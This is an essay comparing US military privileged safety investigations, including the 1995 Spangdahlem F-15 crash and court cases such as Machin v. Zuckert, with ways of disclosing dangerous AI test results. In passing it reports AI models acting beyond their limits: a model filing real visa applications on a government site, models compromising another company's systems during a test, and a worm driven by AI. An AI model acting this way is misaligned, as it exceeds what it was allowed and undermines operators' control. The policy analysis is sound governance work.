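# Privileged Military Safety Investigations as a Model for Disclosing Dangerous AI Test Results

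## What problem does a privileged safety investigation solve?

A privileged safety investigation is a confidential inquiry that an armed force holds after an accident to find the causes and prevent another. In many of these inquiries, investigators can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to punish them or settle a lawsuit. A separate accident investigation, which some US services call a legal or command investigation, collects evidence that commanders, courts and the public can use. The US military calls such an accident a "mishap", meaning an unplanned event that causes injury, death or damage.

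AI companies face a related problem when their own tests show that a system can do something dangerous or has already done it. A frank account of the result may help other developers avoid harm, but it may also give regulators and plaintiffs evidence against the company.

### The crossed rods at Spangdahlem

In May 1995, Air Force mechanics at Spangdahlem air base in Germany crossed two control rods while reattaching them in an F-15 fighter. The rods carry the pilot's stick movements to the surfaces that steer the aircraft. On May 30 the jet crashed into the runway on takeoff, killing its pilot, Major Donald Lowry Jr. According to Time's *PLACING BLAME AT ANY COST*, Technical Sergeant Thomas Mueller did the repair with two other men and double-checked it with a mirror and a flashlight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Aerospace World* (1998) reports instead that Technical Sergeant William Campbell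 crossed the rods and Mueller missed the error when he inspected them.

Mechanics at other bases had crossed the same rods in 1986 and 1991. Both times someone noticed before takeoff that the flaps were not moving properly. Air Force staff wrote afterwards that the mistake was easy to make, and one report included the recommendation "We ought to fix it so they can't be connected wrong." The Air Force neither made that fix nor warned its mechanics. One rod was green and the other white, but both attachment points were green, so the colors did not show which rod went where.

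The Air Force finally alerted its F-15 units to the problem about three weeks after Lowry's death. It also charged Mueller and Campbell with criminally negligent homicide, which Time reported could bring four years in prison. The judge barred the defense from using the earlier errors, and the Secretary of the Air Force, Sheila Widnall, refused to let the two men see a secret crash report that might have helped them. Mueller killed himself in October 1996, the day the court-martial was to open. The Air Force then dropped its case against Campbell in exchange for his leaving the service. A review board later partly cleared Mueller. Its chairman, Lee Baseman, thought Mueller bore some responsibility but said he had carried too much of the burden for missteps that went back at least ten years.

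Nothing in either magazine's account suggests that Mueller or Campbell hid anything from investigators, and since more than one man was at the aircraft, neither was the only possible source. But suppose another mechanic works alone, makes the same mistake, and another F-15 crashes. Investigators can learn from the wreckage that he crossed the rods, but only he can tell them whether the light was bad, a supervisor hurried him, or he misread the colors. He might withhold this because he has heard what happened to Mueller.

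### Why one inquiry may get silence

If a single board looks for causes and also recommends punishment, a mechanic who explains what he did gives the board evidence against him. If he stays silent, the board has to prove his fault some other way, and it may fail if he is the only witness. He therefore has the most reason to stay silent when the board most needs his account. Article 31 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice protects service members from having to incriminate themselves, and the U.S. Air Force (2023) notes in its investigation rules that interviewers may have to advise a witness of that right when they cannot promise him confidentiality.

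The silence endangers other crews, who are flying aircraft with the same rods. Speed also matters. The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011) bases the whole safety privilege on the military's need to find out quickly and correctly why a mishap happened, so that it can prevent another and keep its forces ready. A criminal court is slower. The Spangdahlem court-martial was due to open sixteen months after the crash.

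The case for accountability is also strong. Lowry's widow needed evidence for her lawsuit against the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, over alleged design defects. General Ronald Fogleman, who ran the Air Force, held that the public respected the service because its members held themselves and each other accountable. He had a recent failure in mind. In 1994, F-15s from the same wing had mistakenly shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people, and the wing's commanders had not brought the pilots to court-martial. Mueller and Campbell, who were asking for the crash report, also wanted disclosure. Secrecy that encourages witnesses to talk can leave some of them without a defense.

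Under US Department of Defense rules, safety investigators look for causes to prevent mishaps, while different people conduct the legal investigation and gather evidence for litigation, claims, discipline and public release. An Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, defended the arrangement in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force to Help Maintainers Better Understand Mishaps*, saying, "Without privilege, we don't quickly get to the root cause of a mishap". The moderator of an unofficial Facebook page for airmen suggested a different motive, that the service was tired of news of accidents getting out and of Congress, the media and the public demanding answers.

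The Spangdahlem case can neither confirm nor refute Stefanek's prediction about how witnesses behave, but it does show a limit to what candor can achieve. The Air Force had frank reports about the rods years before Lowry took off, but it left the rods as they were.

### Just culture

An organization can also tackle the problem by adopting a "just culture", a policy of not punishing honest mistakes that people report while still punishing recklessness and intentional wrongdoing. Punishment depends on how the person behaved, not on how much damage resulted. For example, a mechanic who checks his work with a mirror but misses a fault that the design makes likely has made an honest mistake, even if a pilot dies. Signing for an inspection he never carried out would be worse, even if the aircraft landed safely.

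Much of what people do at work falls between those two, such as skipping a step that everybody on the shift skips because the schedule leaves no time for it. Somebody has to decide whether that was a mistake or recklessness, usually after the harm, when feelings run high. The board that reviewed Mueller's case thought the Air Force might have pursued accountability "with such zeal as to leave fairness and equity behind". A mechanic who foresees that kind of pressure may not trust a general policy of leniency.

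A promise of confidentiality is firmer because the investigator makes it explicitly and documents it, so the witness knows before he speaks how the service may use his words. It is also narrower because it does not commit the service to leniency about the mistake. A force could have a safety privilege and still prosecute honest errors, provided it proved them from other evidence.

### The engineer's version

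In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had strayed from a practice copy of a government form to the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). If a similar test at another company had a similar result, the computer logs would record what the model did, but the engineer who ran the test could also explain why the test machine had an open connection to the internet, whether a colleague had objected, and whether an earlier run had gone wrong in the same way without anyone thinking much of it.

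If an engineer writes "we had seen this before" in her account of a dangerous test result, her words can warn engineers elsewhere who are about to run the same kind of test. But a lawyer suing the company can also read them to a jury as evidence of negligence. A cautious company may therefore prefer that she discuss the result by telephone instead of writing it down.

The mechanic fears mainly for himself, so a promise made to him addresses the reason for his silence, but the engineer may have little to fear personally. Her employer carries much of the legal risk, and it also controls what she writes, who edits it and whether it is shared outside the company. A promise to her alone might not make the company any less reluctant to disclose.

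### From hazards to dangerous test results

The F-15 story includes an example of each military term. The U.S. Navy defines a hazard as a potential cause of damage or injury that is under human control, such as rods that fit either way round. A near miss is an undesired event that would have caused harm under slightly different circumstances, such as the errors of 1986 and 1991. A mishap requires actual injury or damage, as in Lowry's crash. Usage varies a little, though, and a U.S. Marine Corps manual (2021) counts near misses as a type of hazard. But a near miss happens on a particular day, often in front of people who can describe it, while a hazard can go unnoticed in a design for years.

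A dangerous test result is a finding from testing that an AI system has a hazardous capability, or that it acted outside the limits its operator had set. The first kind of finding resembles a hazard, in that it describes what a system can do and can be true even if nobody made a mistake. For example, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites June 2026 work in which University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that publicly available AI models could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to the next, and that this worm could adapt its strategy as it spread.

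*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as significant uninstructed actions by one or more AI agents that compromise the rules, controls or security measures by which the operator defines the task or keeps humans in charge. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so obeying a hacker's hidden command does not count. A control near-miss is an occurrence that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

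These AI terms do not exactly match the military ones. A mishap always involves injury or damage, but a control incident need not affect anyone outside the company. The visa applications fit the definition of a control incident, although the State Department processed none of them and reported no compromise of its systems. An Air Force safety officer would probably have called the same outcome a near miss. The number of AI incidents therefore cannot be compared directly with the number of military mishaps.

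One test can also produce both a measured capability and an event to explain. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran a security evaluation to measure a capability, but the safeguards were too weak to stop its models from compromising another AI company's systems, and the researchers then had to explain what had happened. The distinction matters for borrowing from the military because a safety investigation is built around an event and the people who saw it. With a measured capability, there may be no reluctant witness, and the obstacle to disclosure may be that the details would help someone build the worm or that the news would hurt sales.

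### Four protections that people confuse

"Keeping it confidential" can mean several things, and each of them gives the mechanic something different.

| Protection | What it decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Who may see a statement | Mechanics who sign a nondisclosure agreement may read the findings on a crash, but a reporter may not. |
| Privilege | What anyone may use it for | A commander who has read the mechanic's statement may not rely on it for a letter of reprimand. |
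| Immunity | Whether anyone may punish the act | A prosecutor agrees not to charge the mechanic for crossing the rods, whatever the evidence. |
| Classification | Whether national security requires secrecy | The Air Force sends a classified report on a nuclear weapons accident over a secure network, whatever it promised the witnesses. |

The military safety privilege combines confidentiality with privilege in the narrow sense used in the table. According to Air Force Materiel Command, the rule keeps protected material within safety channels, even inside the Department of Defense, and forbids using it for anything except preventing mishaps.

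The promise does not give the mechanic immunity, because a commander can still punish him using the accident investigation or other unprivileged evidence. It covers only what he tells the safety investigator, so it does not protect the same words if he repeats them to the legal investigator. If he lies to the safety investigator, the U.S. Air Force treats his entire statement as unprotected and may use it to discipline him. Privilege is also separate from classification, since many privileged reports contain no national secrets.

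An AI company that asked for "protection" could mean any of the four, and the public would give up something different with each. Confidentiality would keep the engineer's account from newspapers and competitors. Privilege would stop a plaintiff from putting that account before a jury, but the plaintiff could still sue using the logs and other people's testimony. Immunity would remove the threat of liability for the incident itself. Classification could prevent publication even if the company wanted to publish.

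*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that companies currently decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of its limits, and that governments are demanding change. Could AI companies and defense agencies disclose dangerous test results through a two-track system like the military's, with one confidential channel for learning and a separate one for accountability? What would the public gain and lose?

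## How do the US armed forces investigate one accident twice?

Suppose the second F-15 crash happens. A mechanic working alone crosses the control rods, the jet hits the runway on takeoff, and the pilot dies. The jet belongs to the Air Force's Air Combat Command, which has about 1,050 aircraft. Two boards will investigate, and the mechanic will have to decide what to tell each of them.

The Air Force ranks mishaps from Class A, the most serious, to Class E. According to Air Combat Command's *Air Force Safety and Mishap Investigations* (2025), a mishap is Class A if it causes a death, a permanent total disability, the destruction of an aircraft or at least $2.5 million in damage. The Department of Defense instruction that governs all the services still sets the damage threshold at $2 million. The pilot's death alone would put this crash in Class A.

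### From the runway to the final reports

An interim safety board starts work first. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021), rescuing the injured takes priority over preserving evidence. Once the site is safe, the board takes control of the wreckage and collects everything, whether or not it looks relevant, including flight recorder data, fuel and hydraulic fluid, training and medical records, and photographs of ground marks that weather could erase. It also locks the electronic records, so nobody can alter the entry for the rods. Later investigators, including those trying to determine who was to blame, will depend on this evidence.

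The commander of the major command that owned the jet then convenes the Safety Investigation Board. For a Class A mishap on duty, the commander cannot delegate this, although the Air Force's chief of safety can take over the investigation. Air Combat Command's flight safety office picks a senior officer as the board's president, along with other officers, enlisted airmen and technical experts. At least one member must match or outrank the most senior person directly involved in the crash, and none may have a personal interest in the investigation. The manufacturer's engineers may advise the board but cannot be primary members. They may know the control system better than anyone, but their employer could lose a lawsuit if the board blames the design.

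The safety board assembles within days and has about thirty days to report. It normally spends the first week to ten days gathering facts at the crash site and interviewing witnesses, and the next two weeks on its findings and recommendations. It then presents its report to the commander, who can accept it or send the board back to investigate further. The board can work this fast partly because it can decide on causes without a substantial burden of proof. It might conclude that poor light led the mechanic to misread the colors, on evidence that would not satisfy a court.

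The second inquiry is the Accident Investigation Board. The Department of Defense requires a legal investigation of this kind whenever a service loses an aircraft or officials expect a lawsuit, disciplinary action or strong public interest. A commander may not use the safety report to decide whether to hold one. In Air Combat Command, the legal office manages the accident board. The board's investigators can include pilots and commanders, but not anyone who sat on or advised the safety board, or who works full time in safety.

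The two boards' investigations may overlap. The safety board takes priority over every inquiry except a criminal one, but it must let the other investigators see the crash site and the physical evidence. Air Combat Command gives no thirty-day schedule for the accident board. The accident board's public report includes the whole factual part of the safety report, so it cannot be finished until the safety board has settled those facts.

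Members of the safety board do not speak to reporters or the pilot's family about the crash while they are investigating it. The president of the accident board can release facts, but only after checking with the safety board that this will not impede its investigation.

### Two parts, one direction

The safety board writes its report in two parts. The first is purely factual. The second is privileged and contains the confidential testimony and a record of the board's deliberations. One piece of evidence can be privileged while a very similar one is not, as the F-15 case shows.

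| Factual | Privileged |
|---|---|
| A photograph of the crossed rods with a ruler beside them | A photograph of rods that investigators crossed on another F-15 to test a theory |
| An animation made only from raw flight recorder data | An animation that includes the investigators' analysis |
| The maintenance log | An investigator's notes on the log |
| The mechanic's account, if nobody promised him confidentiality | The same account, given under a promise |
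| The observation that both attachment points were green | The finding that the matching colors helped cause the crash, and the recommendation to repaint them |

As the last row shows, the safety board's explanation of the crash is privileged even when it doesn't rely on a confidential witness. The accident board therefore starts from the same wreckage and logs but has to work out the causes itself.

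The legal inquiry can interview the mechanic again, on different terms. The U.S. Air Force's *Participation in a Military or Civil Aircraft Accident Safety Investigation* (2004), a joint instruction with the Army, Navy and Coast Guard, allows a witness in the legal inquiry to have a lawyer. The mechanic's statements can generally be used as evidence against him, so he may choose to stay silent. If he does, the Air Force may know from its first board why he crossed the rods and still publish a second report that leaves the reason out.

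According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Protection of Safety Information*, a set of training slides, safety investigators may have access to all legal investigations, but legal investigators may not see privileged safety material. Nobody promised confidentiality to the witnesses in the legal investigation, so a safety investigator can read their statements without breaking a promise. If legal investigators could read the safety file, a mechanic who was promised confidentiality in the safety investigation would have no reason to believe it.

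The Air Force enforces this by keeping the staff of the two investigations separate. Legal investigators cannot attend the safety board's meetings or its briefing to the commander. An engineer who advises the safety board about the rods cannot advise the accident board on the same crash. Safety board members cannot be witnesses for the accident board, except to supply facts it cannot get otherwise. A service member who misuses privileged material violates the Uniform Code of Military Justice. Accident investigators may read the privileged report only after their own report has final approval, and only if they need it for safety. A pilot who is returning to flying F-15s, for example, might need it.

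The commander is harder to keep separate from the safety investigation, because the officer who convened the safety board hears its full briefing and lawyers from the same command manage the accident board. The Department of Defense protects both the mechanic's confidential statement and any information derived from it. But a commander who has heard the briefing may know exactly which log to ask for, and it would be hard to show whether that idea came from the briefing.

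### The promise of confidentiality

The instruction that sets the conditions for a promise dates from 2011. The Department of Defense index of instructions, which has entries as recent as August 2026, still lists a June 2019 change as the latest. The conditions are these:

- The investigator must make the promise explicitly and document it every time. A witness cannot infer it from the investigator's job.
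- The investigator may give it only as needed to get a witness's forthright cooperation, and never to all witnesses as a blanket.
- The investigator must tell the witness that it covers only what he says under the promise, and not the same information if he gives it to someone else.

Safety investigators may make such promises after any aviation or friendly fire mishap, and after mishaps that involve complex systems and military-unique items, operations or exercises. For other kinds of mishap, the secretary of a military department can authorize promises in the interest of national security.

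The Department of the Air Force has a narrower list. It allows promises in investigations of aviation, space, guided missile, directed energy, nuclear and friendly fire mishaps. It does not normally allow them after accidents with explosives, small arms, chemical agents or motor vehicles, or after accidents on ships, on the ground or off duty. Either of two senior safety officials can approve an exception if one of those accidents involves complex systems or military-unique equipment and a critical witness refuses to talk without a promise.

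Only the president or investigating officer of a safety board can promise a witness confidentiality, and only after judging that the witness is reluctant or has an apparent interest in keeping quiet. The mechanic who crossed the rods would easily qualify. A colleague who volunteers everything he knows might not, and the interviewer would have to tell him that his statement will go to the accident board and may become public. The rule protects hesitant witnesses better than forthcoming ones, so an experienced witness could learn to hesitate. Promising confidentiality to everyone would remove that incentive, but it would also leave the accident board with fewer statements.

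The Air Force can also promise confidentiality to contractors that designed, built or maintained the equipment and take part in the safety investigation, provided that the Air Force keeps sole control of the documents they hand over. The contractors' representatives may not keep notes that contain privileged information. If the Air Force later shares findings with the manufacturer so that the company can correct the rods, nobody may pass those findings to a general counsel's office or to public relations staff.

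An AI company would need a promise more like the manufacturer's than the mechanic's. But the manufacturer gets its promise from the Air Force, which runs the investigation and decides what goes into the report. When a company investigates its own AI system, there is no outsider to make the promise or check that the company tells the truth.

### When investigators suspect a crime

Suppose the safety board discovers that the mechanic signed for an inspection he never did, and that an inspection would have caught the crossed rods. If safety investigators find criminal conduct that helped cause a mishap, the Department of Defense requires them to suspend their work, preserve the evidence, and notify the officer who convened them and the legal and criminal investigators. That officer then decides whether the safety investigation will proceed.

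According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Considerations When Convening USMC Safety Investigations* (2019), an advisory to commanders, a commander deciding whether to halt a safety investigation must weigh the value of the lessons it could produce against the need for criminal proceedings to hold the accused accountable. The commander must consult the Naval Safety Center before halting the investigation, but the decision remains the commander's. The commander must also notify the Naval Criminal Investigative Service if anyone suspects criminal misconduct or if someone has died.

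The advisory also warns prosecutors that courts recognize the safety privilege but may not let some criminal cases go ahead unless the government releases privileged information. A promise that persuaded the mechanic to talk could therefore cause the case against him to fail later. A commander who wants a conviction has a reason to stop the safety board before it takes more statements that the defense could demand.

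If the safety investigation stops, other crews keep flying with the same rods. The Marine Corps encourages parallel, independent investigations in such cases, though a commander may suspend the safety investigation until the legal one is complete. In its training slides, the Corps complained that misunderstandings of the rules had put safety investigations on hold, which "severely degrades root cause analysis".

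When somebody has died, the Air Force's Office of Special Investigations takes precedence over the safety board until investigators have ruled out criminal activity as a possible cause. Even so, the convening commander gives legal investigators only the unprivileged material and the names of the witnesses. If the mechanic had already admitted the false signature in confidence, the legal investigators would still have to prove it from the log or from other people's testimony.

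### The Army, the Navy and the civilian board

The other services separate the two inquiries in the same way, under their own manuals. The U.S. Air Force's *Glossary of References and Supporting Information* (2004) lists one Army regulation for investigating officers and boards and a separate Army pamphlet for accident investigation. GlobalSpec, a catalog of technical standards, lists a July 2023 edition of that pamphlet.

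The Navy and Marine Corps call their legal inquiry a JAGMAN investigation, after the Manual of the Judge Advocate General. The U.S. Navy's *JAGMAN Investigations Handbook* (2024) gives investigating officers checklists and special guidance on deaths and misconduct. Part A of a safety report holds the facts, and Part B holds the privileged material. Only the senior member of a safety board may promise confidentiality, so a unit's safety officer, who investigates mishaps without a board, cannot. The Marine Corps does not let its lawyers see safety reports, whereas the Air Force lets a lawyer see privileged material to make sure that no other investigation uses it.

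Marine Corps trainers taught that a legal investigation finds individuals at fault and is a "Bandaid fix" that leaves root problems unsolved. Those trainers work in safety, though, and the Spangdahlem case suggests that safety reports do not always solve root problems either.

If the F-15 had hit a civilian aircraft, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, would have led the investigation, as it did after an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025. The military may still run parallel safety and legal inquiries, but the NTSB has priority in obtaining evidence. Military staff can help the NTSB gather facts but take no part in deciding the probable cause.

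The change matters most to witnesses. Under the U.S. Air Force instruction of 2004, the NTSB can compel a person to testify, though not to incriminate himself, and he may bring a lawyer. His statement is not privileged, and the relevant portions go into a public record. The NTSB's report is public too, but nobody can use it as evidence in court. A military pilot could therefore give one account to the NTSB for the public record and another to his own service's safety board in confidence. (The Air Force has since issued its own guidance, the U.S. Air Force's *Participation in Military or Civil Aircraft or Space Safety Investigations* (2019).)

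The NTSB publishes its conclusions, and in the 2004 instruction the services themselves accepted that its experience with civil accidents had "established the validity of its method". This weakens the argument that investigators need secrecy to find causes. The comparison is imperfect because the NTSB can reassure witnesses and companies that its conclusions will stay out of court. Still, its example shows that an investigating body can protect people from some legal uses of a report without hiding the report.

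### How lessons reach other units

Other F-15 bases need the safety board's findings before their own mechanics make the same mistake. The Department of Defense requires each service to send lessons promptly to all affected organizations, exchange data about similar equipment with the other services and the Coast Guard, and track each corrective action to completion. After a Class A or B mishap involving a weapon system, the office that manages the system must analyze the contributing hazards and recommend changes to the equipment, especially ones that make human error less likely. After the imagined crash, that office would have to consider rods that fit only one way, which Air Force staff had suggested years before Lowry died.

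The findings are privileged, so sharing them is restricted. A safety chief can show them to officials in the same organization who need them to prevent mishaps and have signed a nondisclosure agreement, but cannot show those officials the mechanic's confidential statement. Allied air forces and other federal agencies can receive findings if they agree to protect them and share their own, but they do not see confidential statements either.

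A service can "sanitize" the report for a wider audience by removing the date and place of the crash, the aircraft's serial number, the names, everything that came from a confidential statement, and any other detail that would identify the mishap. The findings and recommendations that remain are no longer privileged. This works for a routine engine failure. But the Department of Defense acknowledges that heavy publicity or an unusual sequence of events can make a mishap recognizable no matter what the service deletes, and in that case the report stays privileged. This might well apply to a fatal takeoff with crossed control rods.

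### When nothing has crashed

Now suppose the mechanic crosses the rods but notices before takeoff that the controls move the wrong way. Nobody is hurt and nothing breaks, so there is no mishap. The Department of Defense tells the services to consider treating such an event as a near miss under their own rules.

Everyone in the Air Force must report the hazards they identify, and supervisors must ensure that those hazards are eliminated or reduced to an acceptable level. But the Department of the Air Force does not treat hazard investigations as privileged, and investigators may not promise confidentiality in them. The Marine Corps likewise classes hazard reports as factual material, which it may release to the public. A mechanic who admits to crossing the rods may therefore be promised confidentiality if a pilot has died, but not if he reports the error in time to prevent a death.

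There are arguments for leaving hazard investigations unprivileged. A mechanic who caught his own mistake has less to fear than one whose mistake killed somebody, and an unprivileged hazard report can reach every F-15 base without nondisclosure agreements. Air Force supervisors must also report deficiencies in nuclear weapon systems that have caused no damage or injury, under the code name Dull Sword, and the Air Force does not privilege those investigations either.

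Single reports can hide a pattern, as they did with the errors of 1986 and 1991. An Air Force "aggregate" safety study examines two or more similar events together for a shared root cause, and can cover both mishaps and hazards. The study is privileged if it draws on privileged material. These studies are voluntary, so somebody has to notice that the events are alike before one can begin. The Air Force also runs the Line Operations Safety Audit, which collects data on hazards and human error during everyday flying.

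The Air Force does not count damage to equipment in an authorized test as a mishap if the extent of the damage was expected or desired and it happened when planned and for the anticipated reasons. For example, a missile destroying its target drone as planned is not a mishap, but the Air Force would count it as one if the missile veered off and destroyed a parked truck.

Many dangerous AI test results would fall outside the privileged system for one of these reasons. If a tester finds in a planned evaluation that a model can write a computer worm, the test has worked as intended and nothing has broken. An Air Force safety officer would probably file the result as a hazard, so the tester would have to report it and nobody could promise her confidentiality.

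## What keeps the privileged part out of court and out of public view?

The military wrote the rules that separate the two boards, and its regulations cannot by themselves stop a judge from ordering the Air Force to hand over a document. If the dead pilot's widow sues the maker of the F-15 and asks for the mechanic's statement, the promise of confidentiality he received holds only as far as the courts uphold it. Judges have protected some of these statements since 1963.

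### A bomber, a propeller and a subpoena

On May 17, 1956, an Air Force B-25 bomber took off from a base in Denver. One of the pilots reported that a propeller was spinning too fast, and the plane crashed as the crew tried to return. The only survivor was Jack Machin, a navigator on active duty, according to the U.S. District Court in Washington. He sued United Aircraft Corporation, which made the propeller assemblies. As he remembered it, the right propeller raced and then failed to "feather", meaning that its blades did not turn edge-on to the wind to reduce drag.

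Machin wanted the Air Force's accident report to support his memory. An official let him look at it briefly but not copy it or take notes. The Air Force later offered him a summary and a list of witnesses, and he responded by subpoenaing the Secretary of the Air Force.

The Secretary argued that releasing the report would damage the flight safety program, not that the report contained military secrets, which the Supreme Court had already protected in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The Air Force's Inspector General explained that investigators could not compel testimony, so they promised witnesses that their statements would stay inside the Air Force and be used only for flight safety. He said many witnesses would hold back without that promise. Technical experts from the aviation industry "could not be expected to find their company at fault" if a plaintiff could use their reports against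 the company.

The federal appeals court in Washington largely agreed. In *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963), it held that a report obtained largely through promises of confidentiality should be privileged if disclosing it would hamper an important government program. The court thought this especially true when the government was not a party to the lawsuit and the Secretary had cooperated. He had agreed to let Air Force witnesses refresh their memories from their own statements and testify, and had offered 34 photographs of the wreckage.

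But the court did not protect the whole report. It held that three kinds of material were privileged:

- testimony from private parties who took part in the investigation, such as a manufacturer's engineers
- any conclusion based "in any fashion" on that testimony
- the Air Force's own deliberations and policy recommendations

The findings of the Air Force mechanics who examined the wreckage were not privileged. The judges reasoned that the mechanics would do the same work even if they knew their conclusions might appear in a lawsuit.

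The privilege only roughly separates opinions from facts, because some opinions can be disclosed. The Secretary offered Machin the mechanics' reports with the opinions deleted, but the court said this read its ruling too narrowly. If a mechanic thought that United Aircraft's negligence had caused a defect in the propeller, Machin could have that opinion too. In the F-15 case, the widow could use *Machin* to ask for an Air Force mechanic's opinion, formed while examining the wreckage, that the rod attachments were badly designed, but not for the same opinion from a McDonnell Douglas engineer who had spoken in confidence.

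The court also held that a judge, not the Secretary, must decide which passages were privileged, and that a judge could read a report containing no military secrets without causing substantial harm. When the dispute returned to the D.C. Circuit in *In Re Subpoena Served Upon Eugene M. Zuckert* (1964), the court let the trial judge examine the entire file privately, or "in camera". The Air Force would have five days to object before anything went to Machin.

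### From company engineers to airmen

*Machin* protected the testimony of private parties, which does not cover service members such as military mechanics. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama drew that distinction in *McFadden v. Avco Corporation* (1967), a lawsuit over a fatal Army helicopter crash. Avco, the defendant, wanted the statements that two surviving lieutenants had given to Army investigators. The judge accepted that industry representatives might need some protection, but he ordered the Army to produce the lieutenants' statements. The Army had offered to let both men testify instead, but he said the parties should have what the men had said when their memories were fresh.

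The Air Force did better in the Eighth Circuit's *Brockway v. Department of the Air Force* (1975). Brockway's son, a second lieutenant, had died in a training crash in Louisiana in 1972. Brockway requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal documents without giving a reason. He wanted them only to learn why the plane had crashed, not for a lawsuit. The Air Force eventually gave him the legal inquiry's full report and part of the safety report. It withheld airmen's statements to the safety board, but gave him the witnesses' names and addresses and offered to let each witness review his statement and decide whether to share it.

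The appeals court allowed the Air Force to withhold the statements. In its brief to the Supreme Court, *United States of America, Petitioner v. Weber Aircraft Corporation, et al* (1983), the Justice Department could cite two federal appeals courts that had ruled this way. A third had disagreed, and the Supreme Court took up that case.

### How the privilege entered freedom-of-information law

In October 1973, the engine of an Air Force F-106B failed in flight, and the pilot, Captain Richard Hoover, was severely injured when he ejected. He sued the companies responsible for the ejection equipment. Two of them, Weber Aircraft and Mills Manufacturing, wanted the statements that Hoover and the airman who rigged his parachute equipment had given to safety investigators. Under *Machin*, they could not get the statements through the lawsuit, so they requested them under FOIA, as any member of the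 public could.

The fifth of the Act's nine exemptions lets an agency withhold internal memorandums and letters that a private party could not legally obtain in litigation against the agency. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this exemption covered the statements because they were internal memorandums and the *Machin* privilege would normally keep them from a litigant.

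The lower court had read the exemption as covering only privileges that Congress explicitly recognized when it debated the Act. The justices unanimously rejected this reading because the text contained no such limit. They also pointed out that it would let a company that had been denied privileged papers in court get them simply by filing a FOIA request.

The Court held that FOIA incorporates the *Machin* privilege, but it did not rule on whether the D.C. Circuit had been right to recognize that privilege. The companies disputed whether investigators had actually promised confidentiality but otherwise conceded that the privilege covered the statements, so the Court assumed "without deciding" that the statements were privileged.

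The justices also noted that a company can sometimes obtain privileged material in its own lawsuit by showing a particular need for it. Under FOIA, the requester's need is irrelevant. A grieving father who files a FOIA request to understand a crash therefore has less chance of getting the material than a manufacturer defending itself against a claim.

By 1984, Congress had failed several times to act on bills that would have written the privilege into law. The Court did not treat this inaction as a rejection, because the federal rules of evidence leave questions of privilege to judges. The mechanic's protection in court therefore depends on earlier judges' decisions, which later judges can read narrowly.

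### What Congress requires the services to release

In 1992, Congress set disclosure rules for military crash investigations in section 2254 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Treatment of reports of aircraft accident investigations*. The section defines an "accident investigation" as any investigation of an aircraft accident except a "safety investigation", which is conducted solely to determine the cause and obtain information that may prevent similar accidents. It doesn't ban the release of safety reports or create a safety privilege, but its disclosure rules apply only to accident investigations, so anyone who wants the safety board's report must request it under FOIA, subject to the fifth exemption.

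The definition of a safety investigation includes the word "solely." If the Air Force used a single inquiry both to look for causes and to gather evidence against the mechanic, the inquiry would not meet that definition, and the disclosure rules would apply to its records.

For accident investigations, the service must release unclassified tapes, scientific reports and other factual information to anyone who asks, even before the final report is finished. The material must be of a kind that the service would release with the final report anyway, and its early release must not undermine either investigation or compromise national security. A reporter could use this rule to ask for a laboratory's analysis of the crossed rods. The safety investigators may not release the material themselves.

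The final report must also give the accident investigators' opinion of the cause if they have enough evidence to form one, or otherwise describe any factors that they think substantially contributed. But no civil or criminal court may consider those opinions as evidence or treat them as an admission of liability. Even if the widow read in the public report that the matching colors caused her husband's death, she would still have to prove it to a jury with other evidence. Congress had protected the NTSB's conclusions in the same way.

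A neighboring section, 2254a, lets the Secretary of Defense exempt from FOIA the data that the services gather through their flight operations quality assurance systems, which analyze recordings from everyday flights. The Secretary must first find in writing that the information is sensitive and that the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the reasons for withholding it. Because the exemption does not depend on a crash or on a witness's fear of speaking, it may be a closer precedent for AI test logs than anything in *Machin*.

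### Why families sue the manufacturer

Machin, Hoover and Major Lowry's widow all sued manufacturers, although the Air Force flew and maintained the aircraft. A lawsuit against the government would almost certainly have failed. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, but the Supreme Court held in *Feres v. United States* (1950) that service members cannot use the Act for injuries that arise out of, or in the course of, activity "incident to service". The ruling also bars claims by the families of service members who died, however careless the government was.

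The Court reasoned that the relationship between soldiers and the government is distinctively federal, so it should not depend on the negligence law of the state where a soldier is posted. It also noted that injured service members already receive benefits without suing. Later decisions added that such lawsuits would have judges second-guessing commanders and could damage discipline. But the doctrine may not apply when an Army truck hits a soldier who is on leave, and in 2019 Congress opened a claims process for malpractice by military doctors.

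Civilians do not face this bar. After a helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in 2025, the airline passengers' families sued, and Bloomberg's *US Admits Liability in Chopper-Jet Crash Over Potomac River* reported that the government had admitted liability. The helicopter crew's families could not ordinarily bring the same claim.

*Feres* protects the government but not its suppliers. According to Axios' *Families of Marines killed in 2022 Osprey crash sue Bell, Boeing, Rolls-Royce* (2024), the families of four Marines killed in the 2022 crash accused Bell, Boeing and Rolls-Royce of failing to address known mechanical failures in the V-22 Osprey aircraft and of being untruthful with the government and service members about its safety. Curley's *Boeing, Rolls-Royce Say Claims Still Fail In Osprey Suit* (2026) reported that, four years after the crash, the companies were still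 asking the court to dismiss claims of fraudulent concealment and breach of contract. In a separate Osprey case, Bloomberg Law's *Boeing, Bell Textron Avoid State-Law Case Over V-22 Osprey Crash* (2026) reported that a judge dismissed state-law claims from the estates of eight service members but let them refile under a federal law on deaths at sea.

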